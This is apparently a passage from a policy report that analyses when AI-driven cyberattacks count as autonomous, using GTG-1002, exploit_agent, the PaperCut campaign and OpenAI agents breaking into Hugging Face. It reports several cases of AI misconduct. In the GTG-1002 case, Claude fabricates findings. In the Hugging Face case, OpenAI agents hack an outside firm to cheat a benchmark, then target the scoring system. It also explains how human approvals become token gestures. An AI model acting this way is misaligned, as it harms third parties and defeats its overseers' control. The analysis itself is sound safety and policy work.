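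Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. Graham told Congress much the same. This reasonably answers the charge that the company had failed to help defenders, though smaller organisations without such agreements might disagree. Sharing the indicators doesn't settle how autonomous the attack was, because no one can tell from a server address whether a person or a model decided to use the server.

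Logs would be more useful for that purpose. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reports that Dan Tentler, a co-founder of the security company Phobos Group, said he would like to see some. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attack. But in comments quoted by CyberScoop, she wrote that outsiders still didn't know which tasks AI had really sped up, where the model had gone wrong or "how often humans had to intervene". An institution ruling on an autonomous-attack trigger would need these facts, and the November report supplies only ranges and examples.

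Some observers also doubted the percentage. PC Gamer noticed that the full report applied the 80 to 90 percent figure to tactical operations while the website applied it to the whole campaign, and could not tell whether the two meant the same thing. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, found the figure hard to believe. She said in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* that linking the phases of a complex attack was still difficult without human checks, and that the campaign looked like "a hybrid model" in which people supervised the critical decisions. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University found many of the details believable but thought Anthropic had probably overstated the autonomy.

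*Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* reports that some sceptics went further and argued that AI agents could not yet carry out multi-step tasks without human input. Eight months after Anthropic's report, OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face with nobody directing it. Models improved a great deal in between, so this doesn't prove that Claude did 80 or 90 percent of the work in September 2025, but it is no longer plausible to dismiss the figure just on the grounds that agents need constant help.

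A third group of objections concerned the tools. Beaumont called the techniques "off-the-shelf things which have existing detections". Bob Rudis of the security firm GreyNoise thought that AI had made attacks faster and probably cheaper for a tiny fraction of attackers without meaningfully changing the threat. Anthropic's own report also describes the campaign as relying overwhelmingly on open-source tools. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, told Live Science that people who dismissed the attacks as basic were missing the point. He agreed that the attacks were trivial, but he was worried that the AI had largely orchestrated them.

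Anthropic later published figures that support both sides of this argument. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity. GTG-1002 used 30 known attack techniques, about the same number as dozens of attackers rated medium risk, yet it received the maximum risk score of 100. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to how the group had Claude link the techniques together and make decisions as it went. Anthropic devised the score and Klein helped write the study, so the 100 isn't independent evidence. The technique count is more persuasive, because by reporting it Anthropic concedes the critics' point that the methods were ordinary.

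The use of ordinary methods hardly matters to the meaning of "without humans", though, because an agent that breaks in with common tools may still have had nobody directing it. Mitrokotsa's version of the objection, that existing frameworks and scripts could have achieved similar efficiencies, matters more. If she is right, some of the 80 to 90 percent is work that hackers had already automated before language models existed, and the figure overstates what the AI contributed.

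Critics also questioned Anthropic's motive. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. The security professional Daniel Card called the announcement "a marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Jones (2025), in *Spotting cybercrime is working for Anthropic's marketing*, argued that the disclosure made Claude look powerful and Anthropic look responsible, though she also cited research finding that scandals tend to damage a company's image. LeCun was not neutral either, since Meta competed with Anthropic and had released open models.

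Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason to distrust some parts of its report more than others. A company that wants its model to look formidable has a reason to round up the AI's share of the work. It has much less reason to invent human approvals, failed intrusions or a model that made up some of its findings, and Anthropic reported all three. Klein also volunteered to CyberScoop that the operation was "not fully automatic or fully agentic". The human checkpoints are therefore probably the most reliable part of the account, and the percentage of work credited to the AI is probably the least reliable.

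China's foreign ministry responded that the country does not support hacking. Some commentators were puzzled that the hackers chose an American model. The researcher known as the Grugq asked why Chinese hackers would need one if China was doing so well in AI. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, suggested to CyberScoop that the group had wanted people to notice the attack, as a message to Washington. Just Security argued that attacking 30 organisations and taking whatever was available fitted China's large, business-like hacking groups perfectly. If Saade is right, the division of labour between the hackers and Claude may not be typical, because a group putting on a demonstration could have given Claude more of the work than the spying required.

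### What later accounts add

Several organisations have since repeated or reinterpreted the story, but they add little independent evidence. MITRE, an American nonprofit that maintains a widely used catalogue of hacking techniques, gave the campaign its own entry, *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*. The entry closely follows Anthropic's account, including its claim of "minimal human involvement". It gives the account some support, because MITRE found it credible enough to record, but it can't confirm how the work was divided between people and the AI.

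Palo Alto Networks, which sells AI-based defences, also draws on Anthropic's report in *Crossing the Autonomy Threshold* (2025). The company describes people's role as "a thin layer of supervisory human control" and says that the attacker who is on the loop has arrived. But it also writes that a person controlled each move from one phase to the next, which puts the operator in the loop, even if the supervision was light.

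Republicans in Congress drew a more cautious conclusion from the same report. When they asked Anthropic to testify, they called the campaign "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous" in the title of the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025). Three weeks later, Graham called it "highly autonomous" in his written testimony, though no new facts about the attack had come out to explain the difference.

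The best support for Anthropic's account is that the company kept finding attacks with the same division of labour. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. By then, the GTG-1002 way of working had spread to every class of attacker Anthropic investigated, from suspected state groups to individuals. AI carried out or coordinated most of the operations, while people still set the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen. The evidence again comes from Anthropic's view of its own model, but a pattern across many unrelated attackers is less likely to come from misreading one set of logs.

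In 2025, the operators of GTG-1002 had to build their own attack framework, which Klein considered the hardest part. A year later, according to Anthropic, anyone could download a framework, such as PentAGI, that reproduced much of it. An operator who did so could use the same model and keep all of GTG-1002's checkpoints, yet do far less work than the original operators.

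## Human approval checkpoints: when a yes counts

At an approval checkpoint, the AI waits for a human to approve the next step. If the operators of GTG-1002 had left without authorising an exploit, that break-in would have stopped there until they approved it.

### Gates, vetoes and notices

With a veto, the AI announces what it is about to do, gives the operator a minute to object, and goes ahead if nobody answers. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call a required approval a gate and a veto a switch. On a widely used scale of automation, the computer acts at level 5 if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. Baum and Laux argue that these adjacent levels differ in kind. Nothing passes a gate until the human approves it, whereas a veto affects the outcome only when the human uses it.

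A checkpoint requires that a person can act before the step takes effect, no matter how long the agent has to wait. For example, an agent has a checkpoint if it draws up a list of break-ins overnight and starts them only after someone approves the list in the morning. If it breaks in overnight and sends a report in the morning, there is no checkpoint, because the operator had no say in the break-ins.

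You can tell these arrangements apart by what happens if the operator falls asleep. At a checkpoint, the attack stops. With a veto, it continues, and the operator misses the chance to prevent the step. With a notice, it also continues, but the operator could not have prevented the step even if awake.

Operators can also set limits in advance, such as a list of networks the agent must leave alone. Ghanem's *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) distinguishes such limits from approval in its autonomy scale for security software. At level 2 a person approves each action, and at level 3 the machine acts within limits a person set beforehand, while somebody watches and can halt it. He thinks most disputes about "human oversight" are over which of these two levels people mean.

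One attack can combine all of these. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that asks before changing lanes, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency without asking. An agent might likewise wait for approval before breaking in, allow a human to veto which machines it searches, and report the files it copied only after it has finished. A claim that a human approved the attack is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which steps.

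### The argument that waiting rules out autonomy

Many people's first thought is that an attack which waits for a human yes can't be autonomous. Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. An attack is autonomous only if it can succeed with no human act after it starts.
2. At an approval checkpoint, the AI cannot go on without a human act.
3. This attack had a checkpoint somewhere between its start and its success.
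4. So this attack was not autonomous.

The second premise is the definition of a checkpoint. Baum and Laux support it even for the laziest approvals, since they count a mandatory sign-off as a gate "however routine". The third premise is a factual claim and can be false. For example, if the only checkpoint comes after the agent has copied the data out, the theft has already succeeded by the time the agent asks for approval.

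"Can succeed" has two meanings in the first premise, and the argument seems to work only because it switches between them. The phrase may describe the attack as the operator set it up, or what the AI is able to do. The second premise is true only of the set-up. The AI has to wait because somebody programmed the software around it to wait, and the same person could delete the checkpoint in a few minutes. But a clause that halts training exists because models have become dangerous, so its drafters presumably care about what the AI is able to do.

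The simple argument has some merit. Anyone with the attacker's software can check whether it waits for approval, without having to judge how carefully a person was thinking. A checkpoint also gives someone a chance to end the attack, so the argument might be good enough for a clause aimed only at agents that nobody can stop.

### The human-removal test

The main objection to counting approvals against autonomy is that they may not have affected the outcome. Suppose a script had replaced the operator and answered yes at every checkpoint. If the intrusion would still have succeeded, the approvals show that the operator was cautious, but they aren't evidence of a limit in the AI's abilities.

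The test removes only the approvals. A person may still have chosen the victim or restarted the agent after it got stuck, and those contributions need their own tests. The test also separates permission from information. If the operator answered "yes, but use the other account", an automatic yes would omit the instruction about the account, and the attack may well fail without it. An operator who replies this way is giving directions at a checkpoint as well as permission.

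It is sometimes obvious whether human approval affected a past attack. If the operator approved every request and added nothing, automatic approval would have led to the same actions, only sooner. If the operator refused a request, investigators have to work out what the refused step would have done. It might have set off an alarm and ended the intrusion, or only delayed it by ten minutes.

This test treats an attentive reviewer who had no reason to refuse the same as one who never looked. Baum and Laux discuss a similar case, in which a person watches a system closely and never needs to step in. They write that this person makes no causal difference to the outcome, but that a faulty output "would have been" prevented. So the test can be right about a single attack but a poor guide to how the AI would do in the next one, when there may be something for the reviewer to catch.

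### The human as a filter

Defenders of the simple argument can reply that a person who catches false findings and reckless moves does work the AI could not do. GTG-1002 partly supports this. Anthropic reported that Claude claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work and presented publicly available information as critical discoveries, so the attackers had to check all its claimed results carefully. If they had approved everything automatically, they might have pursued many dead ends.

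How much human review matters depends on the kind of error. An agent finds out that a password is false as soon as it tries it, because the login fails. It loses a little time and may trigger an alert on the defender's side. If an agent steals a worthless document and labels it secret, no failed login reveals the mistake. Somebody has to know what the document is worth, and that could determine whether a spying operation succeeds. A reckless agent may learn that a move was too noisy only when the defenders have shut it out.

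A program can also do the filtering. In the final of a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, systems working under a strict no-human rule found 54 of 63 planted software flaws, according to Ghanem. They produced accepted patches for 68 percent of the flaws they found. Ghanem argues that machines can safely work alone where an independent check exists, such as whether a program crashes or a test fails. An attacker could use the same sort of check. If the operator only weeded out passwords that don't work, a short script could have done that instead.

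A drafter might also consider how skilled a reviewer must be for their approval to count. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, faced a similar problem in defining when AI can rapidly improve itself with "little human assistance". They allowed help from a handful of people with generic technical skills. By that standard, an attack would still count as autonomous if the reviewer did only what any competent office worker could do, but not if the reviewer was an experienced hacker who recognised a trap.

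The reply therefore refutes the view that approvals never matter. But it does not show that waiting for approval is enough to stop an intrusion from counting as autonomous, because it makes the outcome depend on what the human caught. If the operator caught nothing, the reply gives no reason to count the approval.

### Testing a model and judging an attack

The human-removal test suits a capability trigger much better than an event trigger, because an evaluator can rerun the attack without the human. She builds a practice network and has the agent attack it with a skilled reviewer at each checkpoint. Then she resets the network and runs the attack again with a script that always says yes. After 30 runs of each, she compares how often the agent got in. If it got in 24 times with the reviewer and 23 times with the script, the reviewer added little. If it got in only 6 times with the script,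 the reviewer was doing something the agent needed.

The evaluator can also look at why the automated runs failed, or replace the script with an automatic check and see whether the gap closes. But reckless actions carry too little penalty on practice networks without defenders, so the script will look better than it should unless she adds a security team or a good imitation of one.

For an event trigger, the same question concerns a single past intrusion, which investigators can only partly reconstruct. The victim has since changed its network, the developer may have replaced the model, and the defenders won't respond as they did during the intrusion. Investigators may not even know which steps the operator refused, because a refused step leaves no trace on the victim's machines.

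### Token approvals in data protection law

European lawyers have spent years on a similar problem. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A bank that lets a computer refuse loans therefore has a reason to involve an employee in those decisions. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine on Uber to Article 22.

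A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring agency, how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA replied that it only supplied scores and that its customers made the decisions. But the German court hearing her case found that a low score led banks to refuse in almost all cases. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing the score was itself an automated decision where the bank "draws strongly" on it. The judges wrote that treating the score as mere preparation would risk letting companies get round the GDPR's limits on automated decisions (Article 22).

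By the same reasoning, if an operator nearly always agrees with the AI, the decision to break in would be made when the AI recommends it. The analogy is imperfect because SCHUFA and the banks were separate companies, and the judges were worried about a gap in people's rights between them. The judges also had a finding about what banks did across many loan applications, and nobody is likely to have a similar finding about a hacker.

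The UK has since put this idea into law. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. This part of the Act came fully into force in February 2026. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, says in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) that human involvement in automated decision-making (ADM) must be active and "not just a token gesture". A person must review the decision while the outcome can still change. Spot checks are not enough, because they miss some decisions, and having designed the system is not enough either. By this standard, a hacker who wrote an agent's instructions and sampled its work would not be meaningfully involved in its decisions.

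The same Act has a much weaker rule for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process includes no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". An approval prompt that nobody read would seem to provide that opportunity, and so might a veto that nobody used. If a treaty used this wording, almost no attack with a human supervisor would count as autonomous.

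Even the stricter wording leaves room for argument. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that a human's formal presence may be enough to avoid the Act's safeguards even where the machine decides in practice. The ICO's draft guidance is firmer, but the regulator's *AdTech 3.0* (November 2026) still described its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) says a planned code of practice should carry more weight because courts will have to take it into account.

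Most of the employers described in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* believed that their recruitment software only supported human decisions, but the evidence suggested that the software was often making them. In one case study, a manager trained to review every applicant reads the "green" applications but only glances at the "red" ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts the red rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button each time. The employers may have been honest, since they had a procedure that required review and assumed that people followed it. A hacker's account of how he supervised an AI could be wrong for the same reason.

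### What a real approval takes

A token approval is a yes that has no effect on what happens, because the person gives it without real review or without the power to refuse. Five conditions separate a real approval from a token one. Most of them appear in the ICO's draft guidance, and Ghanem suggests ways to measure them.

The first is information. The operator needs the evidence behind a proposal and some idea of how sure the AI is. In an intrusion, that might mean seeing the server's actual response, because the model's report of success could be fabricated.

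The reviewer also has to be competent to judge that evidence. Someone who bought an attack tool but couldn't read its output would approve good and bad plans alike. Ghanem's test of competence is to plant errors and count how many the reviewer catches without help.

The third condition is time. Ghanem requires that the time available for the decision be longer than a competent reviewer needs. Two minutes may be plenty for deciding whether to use one well-tested exploit, but it is far too little for checking dozens of findings that took an agent four hours to assemble.

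Fourth, the operator must have the power to refuse, and a refusal must stop the step. The operator does not really have that power if the agent rephrases its request until it gets a yes, or if a boss punishes delays. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) describes the regulator's advice that reviewers need to be confident they won't suffer for overriding the machine.

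The last condition is a record of refusals. According to the same advice, if reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated. The record matters because outsiders have little other evidence. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, consider it almost impossible to prove from outside that a human actually made a decision. *Unequal Uncertainty* suggests making reviewers give reasons when they agree as well as when they disagree, though someone could fake these reasons with a language model.

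Even when an approval meets the first four conditions, automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's recommendations too much, can prevent a real review. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes research from 1999 in which flight crews followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when the automation was present. Ghanem cites Parasuraman and Manzey, who found the effect in both experts and novices and found that training did little to remove it. People became less vigilant because the machine was reliably right, and more vigilant when its reliability varied.

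This suggests that a checkpoint becomes less effective as models improve. In 2025 an operator who had just seen Claude invent a password had a good reason to read the next report closely. After fifty correct reports in a row, the same operator would probably skim the next one, but the log would include an approval in both cases.

Ghanem proposes measuring the problem by dividing the rate at which a reviewer misses the AI's own errors by the rate at which they miss errors planted by someone else. If a reviewer misses 5 of 20 planted false findings (25 percent) and 15 of 20 that the model produced itself (75 percent), the ratio is 3, meaning the reviewer is three times as likely to miss the model's own errors. One likely cause is that the reviewer reads the model's conclusion first and adopts its assumptions. Ghanem therefore wants reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the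 model's, and he cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which this reduced over-reliance.

None of this evidence comes from hackers, who may be more careful than most reviewers. An operator who approves a clumsy break-in may lose weeks of access or end up in prison, whereas a bank clerk who wrongly approves a refusal loses nothing. But hackers who run thirty attacks at once do so to save labour, and reviewing each one carefully would use up much of that saving.

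### What five approvals can show

Counting refusals in the records of an attack may not show whether the operator exercised judgment. In GTG-1002, people made perhaps four to six important decisions per attack. If an attack had five checkpoints and the operator approved every one, the operator could still have considered each decision.

Five approvals in a row are too few to show that an operator rarely refuses requests. Let *p* be the share of such requests the operator would refuse in the long run. If each request has the same independent chance of refusal, the probability of five approvals in a row is (1 − *p*)⁵, which is about 5 percent when *p* is 45 percent. So at the usual 95 percent confidence level, five straight approvals are compatible with an operator who refuses almost half of requests. After fifty approvals with no refusal, the highest compatible refusal rate falls to about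 6 percent.

A low refusal rate doesn't prove that the reviewer was careless either, since the AI may have made only good proposals. Ghanem addresses this by comparing the refusal rate with the AI's known error rate. The last column of the table shows this comparison for an AI that makes a bad proposal one time in five.

| Approvals, with none refused | Highest true refusal rate (95 percent confidence) | Chance that the AI made no bad proposals |
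|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53 percent | 41 percent |
| 5 | 45 percent | 33 percent |
| 6 | 39 percent | 26 percent |
| 50 | 6 percent | About 1 in 70,000 |

With five checkpoints, there is a one-in-three chance that a perfect reviewer would have found nothing to refuse. With fifty, the AI would almost certainly have made some bad proposals, so a reviewer who refused none almost certainly missed some. Four to six approvals without a refusal therefore cannot show whether the reviewer would have stopped a bad proposal.

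Combining approvals from several attacks would lower the ceiling. Bringing it below 5 percent takes 59 approvals without a refusal, or about ten to fifteen complete intrusions at four to six approvals each. The same person would have to have reviewed all of them, and the same model would have to have made the proposals. The handful of confirmed intrusions in GTG-1002 would not have been enough.

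## Target selection: who decided what to attack

Target selection needs its own test because how closely an operator reviews the AI's steps does not show who chose the victim. An operator may pick the victim carefully and then approve every step without looking, or may read every request closely even though the AI suggested a victim the operator had never heard of.

### How much an instruction decides

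An operator's instructions can leave the AI more or less choice over what to attack. The table lists five kinds of instruction, from least choice to most.

| Instruction | Example | What the person decides | What the AI decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named victim | "Get this freight company's payroll records" | The victim | Which machines and files to go for |
| A list | "Break into these 40 companies" | Every victim, if the person has read the list | The order |
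| A class of victims | "Break into French news sites" | The kind of victim | Who belongs to the class, and which members to attack |
| A bare objective | "Make money by hacking" | That there will be victims | Who they are |
| A task that asks for no attack on any outsider | "Solve these practice exercises" | Nothing about victims | Whether to attack anyone, and whom |

A person who names the victim in the instruction, or who writes or reads the list of targets, has chosen what to attack. But an AI can also write the list, and an operator who starts an attack on four thousand addresses without reading them has given only token approval. The operator's instructions about what to look for determined those victims. Those instructions probably described a class of targets.

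A person who gives an agent a class of targets may decide almost everything about what it attacks, or almost nothing. If the class is "every server that runs this unpatched program" and the agent attacks all of them, nobody has to choose between them. "A French company with poor security" fits thousands of firms, so if the agent attacks one of those, the person chose the country and the AI chose the company.

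An evaluator could tell these cases apart by giving the same instruction to several unrelated agents and comparing their victims. The more the victims differ, the less the instruction determined the targets. Suppose she builds a practice internet of 500 companies, 50 of which run the unpatched program. Agents ordered to attack every company that runs it should end up with nearly the same 50. Agents ordered to make money by hacking might attack ten companies each, and if they chose at random, two agents would have any victim in common only about 18 percent of the time.

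Agents can also choose the same victim even when no instruction mentioned it, because they reason alike. Ten agents with the goal of making money might all attack the same poorly secured bank. A shared victim therefore shows that a person chose the target only if that person also wanted an attack on whatever fitted the description.

A human who describes a class of targets instead of naming one has chosen the target only if the description determines, at least roughly, who gets attacked. There is no sharp boundary for when a description becomes too broad to do this, but an instruction that gives only an objective is clearly too broad.

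### The definition of an autonomous weapon

The US Defense Department already uses target selection to define autonomy in weapons. Under the 2023 version of its Directive 3000.09, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A homing missile that a crew fires at a particular ship is semi-autonomous, even though nobody steers it after launch. A drone that circles over an area and attacks whatever it recognises as a radar is autonomous.

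This definition does not depend on how much of the work the machine does. It also includes weapons that an operator can watch and override. If a treaty used it for intrusions, GTG-1002 would be semi-autonomous because people named the targets. An agent that chose its own targets would be autonomous even if someone was watching and could stop it. California's wording in SB 53 would probably exclude that attack because a human was supervising it.

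The comparison fails in several ways, and the directive does not apply to cyberspace capabilities. One difference is that choosing a target is hard for a drone, which has to tell a radar from a hospital generator and may kill people if it makes a mistake. Finding a victim online is easy, since search services list internet-connected machines by the software they run, and worms spread to machines that nobody aimed them at. The hard part of an intrusion is getting in and moving around. A model that breaks into a well-defended company has therefore shown a great deal about its abilities, even if a person supplied the name, while picking a company from a directory shows almost nothing. If a clause required the AI to choose the victim, an attacker could avoid a halt by typing in a name.

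Military commanders also usually limit where a weapon may search and for how long. A circling drone runs out of fuel, but software on a rented server can keep running for months and attack organisations that its operator had never heard of when he started it.

What counts as "the target" is also less clear in a computer network. After a person names a company, the agent still has to decide which machines to enter and whose passwords to use, and it may go through another company's systems on the way. A clause about target selection would have to specify which of these choices it covers. The choice of organisation is probably the best one, because investigators can look for an organisation's name in the operator's instructions.

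### exploit_agent and the French websites

exploit_agent, the system that turned security patches into attacks, comes close to the Defense Department's definition. Somebody had to activate it, but it could then start each attack without approval or further instructions, according to Information Age.

Google learned about the system's targets from the server the hackers had left exposed. Data on it suggested that the operator was mainly interested in French websites in media, entertainment and education. The server also held data stolen from victims and scripts for later stages of an intrusion, such as exploring a network from inside. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) quotes a comment in the configuration file that labels the keys for the AI models "for auto-exploitation (exploit_agent pilot)". If "pilot" means a trial, the operator may have watched the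 system more closely than the system required.

Google did not name a group or a state. It also did not disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked, according to Matthews (2026) in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*. Without that number, outsiders can't tell whether exploit_agent worked regularly or only succeeded a few times by chance.

The evidence of an interest in French websites fits more than one arrangement. The operator may have given the AI a list of sites, or described the kind of site he wanted and let the AI pick them. He may also have let it attack anyone and then followed up only on the French victims. In that last case, he made his selection after the AI had broken in, which is too late to count as choosing whom to attack.

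Even a list of targets from the operator would not have determined which sites were attacked. Suppose he loaded 3,000 French sites in September. In November a software company patches a flaw, and exploit_agent attacks the 40 sites on the list that use the software and have not yet updated it. The operator chose all 40 by listing them, but he could not have known in advance which 40 would be attacked, because that depended on which flaw the company patched and which sites were slow to update. John Hultquist, the Google analyst, told reporters that attackers are mostly still going after known, unfixed flaws, only with "much greater speed and scale", so many victims of such systems will be sites that updated late.

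exploit_agent was therefore probably autonomous from the patch to the break-in, but a person had aimed it. Google's statement that no human was in the loop is compatible with this, because the operator could choose a class of victims or a list before the loop began. A clause that required the AI to choose its own target might not cover exploit_agent at all.

### The PaperCut campaign

A campaign from late August 2026 left much better records of how a person and an AI can share the choice of victims. On 27 August, the Australian company PaperCut published a warning about flaws in its software, which schools and businesses use to manage printing. Four days later a hacker, probably a Russian speaker, began preparing an attack. He eventually used hundreds of AI agents, which ran a DeepSeek model inside Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents. GreyNoise, a security company that monitors internet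 attacks, found that the agents broke into at least 440 PaperCut systems at 395 identified organisations in 48 countries.

The project had its first list of possible victims 34 minutes after it started, more than three hours before the first break-in. Language models compiled the target lists, according to Information Age. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*, which draws on files from the hacker's server, describes the process in more detail. Scripts merged several collections of addresses, the broadest of which contained 4,107, worked out which country each machine was in, removed those in countries the hacker wanted to avoid, and checked which machines would respond. On 1 September, 517 targets went into the main attack. The files do not show exactly how the 4,107 addresses were collected, so a person could have done more of the early searching than Information Age suggests.

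A person was present for part of the work. The AI's notes to itself mention material "requested by user" and a long scan "interrupted by user". GreyNoise's timeline also shows that the software once asked the hacker for permission to continue, about two and a half hours before the first break-in. But he could not have chosen victims one at a time once the main attack began, because the agents got into 11 organisations in 26 seconds.

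The hacker decided that the victims would be running vulnerable PaperCut software and would not be in any of 28 countries, including Russia, China and Brazil. These criteria were narrow, and the agents seem to have attacked nearly every organisation they could find that met them. Another group of agents with the same instruction would probably have attacked much the same organisations. By that test the hacker chose the victims, though he may never have read most of their names. Nearly half of the 440 systems belonged to educational organisations, many of them American. GreyNoise thinks this probably reflects who buys PaperCut rather than a particular interest in schools.

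The agents attacked some systems that the hacker had decided to leave alone. According to GreyNoise's figures, 20 of the 440 systems were in countries on his exclusion list, including nine in South Africa and five in Brazil. GreyNoise does not know why this happened. One possible cause is that the project located machines with a free database, which may have put some of them in the wrong country. Blackpoint Cyber found a later instruction to keep Brazil, South Africa, Nigeria and Zimbabwe off new lists, and those four countries account for 16 of the 20 systems. They were already on the exclusion list the evening before the main attack, so somebody may have noticed the mistakes and repeated the order.

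Another hacker seems to have left more of the choice to the AI. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, described a Chinese-speaking hacker who used a DeepSeek model as an "autonomous offensive operator" and gave it orders through the messaging app Telegram. The agent searched for targets, found attack tools and started attacks without human intervention. The team described him as an opportunist, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits*, so he probably did not care much who the victims were. But Unit 42 attributes the confirmed damage to the hacker's manual exploitation.

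### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Both hackers wanted victims. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody had asked for any.

OpenAI's staff were testing two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. The exercises ask a model to write code that demonstrates an attack on a known software flaw, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The staff had loosened the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking to measure everything the models could do. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, called the testing "totally normal" in an interview with Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*.

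The models chose the victim. According to OpenAI, the models inferred that Hugging Face might host solutions to ExploitGym, then looked for a way into its systems and took secret information that they could use to cheat. Otto's statement that the hack "did not appear aimed at specific targets" is true of what OpenAI's staff intended, but the agents had a specific reason to attack Hugging Face.

The agents also ran part of the attack from a code-testing service that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had set up. Nobody at OpenAI had chosen that customer either. Modal told Axios that the agents had not compromised its own platform.

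METR investigated the breach and found that roughly 700 agents attacked Hugging Face directly over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files about how to beat the test. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* puts the number of agents that collaborated in the "thousands", which seems to be a loose version of the same count. Hugging Face described a shorter attack, with the intruder moving through its systems over a weekend, and California's complaint against OpenAI gives about two and a half days. These shorter figures may cover only the time the agents spent inside Hugging Face's systems, while METR's six days could include earlier attempts to get in.

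Both companies say they discovered the activity themselves. At Hugging Face, an AI system that sorts security alerts flagged the intrusion. OpenAI wrote that its own security team had noticed unusual activity internally, and that Hugging Face had already begun containing the attack when the two teams got in touch. According to California's complaint, OpenAI learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI's staff had noticed something odd but did not yet know what it was. In either case, nobody at OpenAI was following the attack closely enough to direct it.

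The evidence about who chose the victim is unusually good, because the investigators had 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. The three investigators could not read them all in six days, so they relied heavily on AI agents, one of which had taken part in the hack. Ajeya Cotra of METR told Axios that the team did not believe this agent had deceived them but could not rule it out. OpenAI separately said that the models inferred where to look, so the main finding about target selection is reasonably safe.

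### Autonomy and disobedience

The Cloud Security Alliance wrote that no human had directed the attack, which would make the breach the clearest case yet of an attack without humans. No one had named the victim, described a class of targets that included it, or asked for a break-in anywhere outside the test. Having reason to foresee an attack does not amount to choosing its victim, even though California's lawyers call this one "entirely foreseeable" and Axios reports that OpenAI's staff had seen agents take unexpected actions as early as May.

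Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, reads it differently. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he told Stokel-Walker, adding that the agent had not gone rogue and had simply cheated. His view has some merit, because OpenAI wanted the models to solve hacking exercises and had loosened the safeguards against hacking, and the models hacked in order to score well.

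Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, replied that "rogue" is a fair word for behaviour that went so far beyond what OpenAI intended, even if the model had no malicious goals. In his view, some methods are unacceptable whatever the task, and breaking into another firm is clearly one of them. Cotra's findings support him. She told Axios that the agents kept coordinating after they had found the answers and turned their attention to the system that would score them. If the task was to find the answers, they had already finished it. Defining the task as getting a high score, as Woodward still could, would make it so broad that almost anything the agents did to the scoring system would count as doing what they were asked.

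Woodward and Hobbhahn disagree about whether the agents disobeyed, but neither suggests that a person chose Hugging Face as the target. An attack is autonomous to the extent that the AI makes the decisions, and the AI disobeys if those decisions go against what the people in charge wanted. A salesman who is told to win a contract and bribes the customer has decided on the bribe himself, even if his boss would have been pleased. If his boss had forbidden bribes, he would also have disobeyed.

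exploit_agent was autonomous and, as far as anyone knows, obedient. OpenAI's agents were autonomous and did something that nobody at the company wanted. The PaperCut agents did both in one campaign, since they followed the hacker's instructions on 420 systems and broke them on 20. An agent can also be disobedient without being very autonomous, for example if a person directs every step and it slips in one command that the person has just refused.

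### Whether a trigger should treat them alike

A trigger that covered only unintended attacks would exempt every attack that a criminal or a government wanted, however little they did to carry it out. It would exempt exploit_agent and a far more capable successor. Investigators would also have to find out what the operator wanted, and with most attacks they have only the victim's side of the evidence. A drafter might still want this limit, on the grounds that a halt should respond to AI that people cannot control and that the police can deal with hackers.

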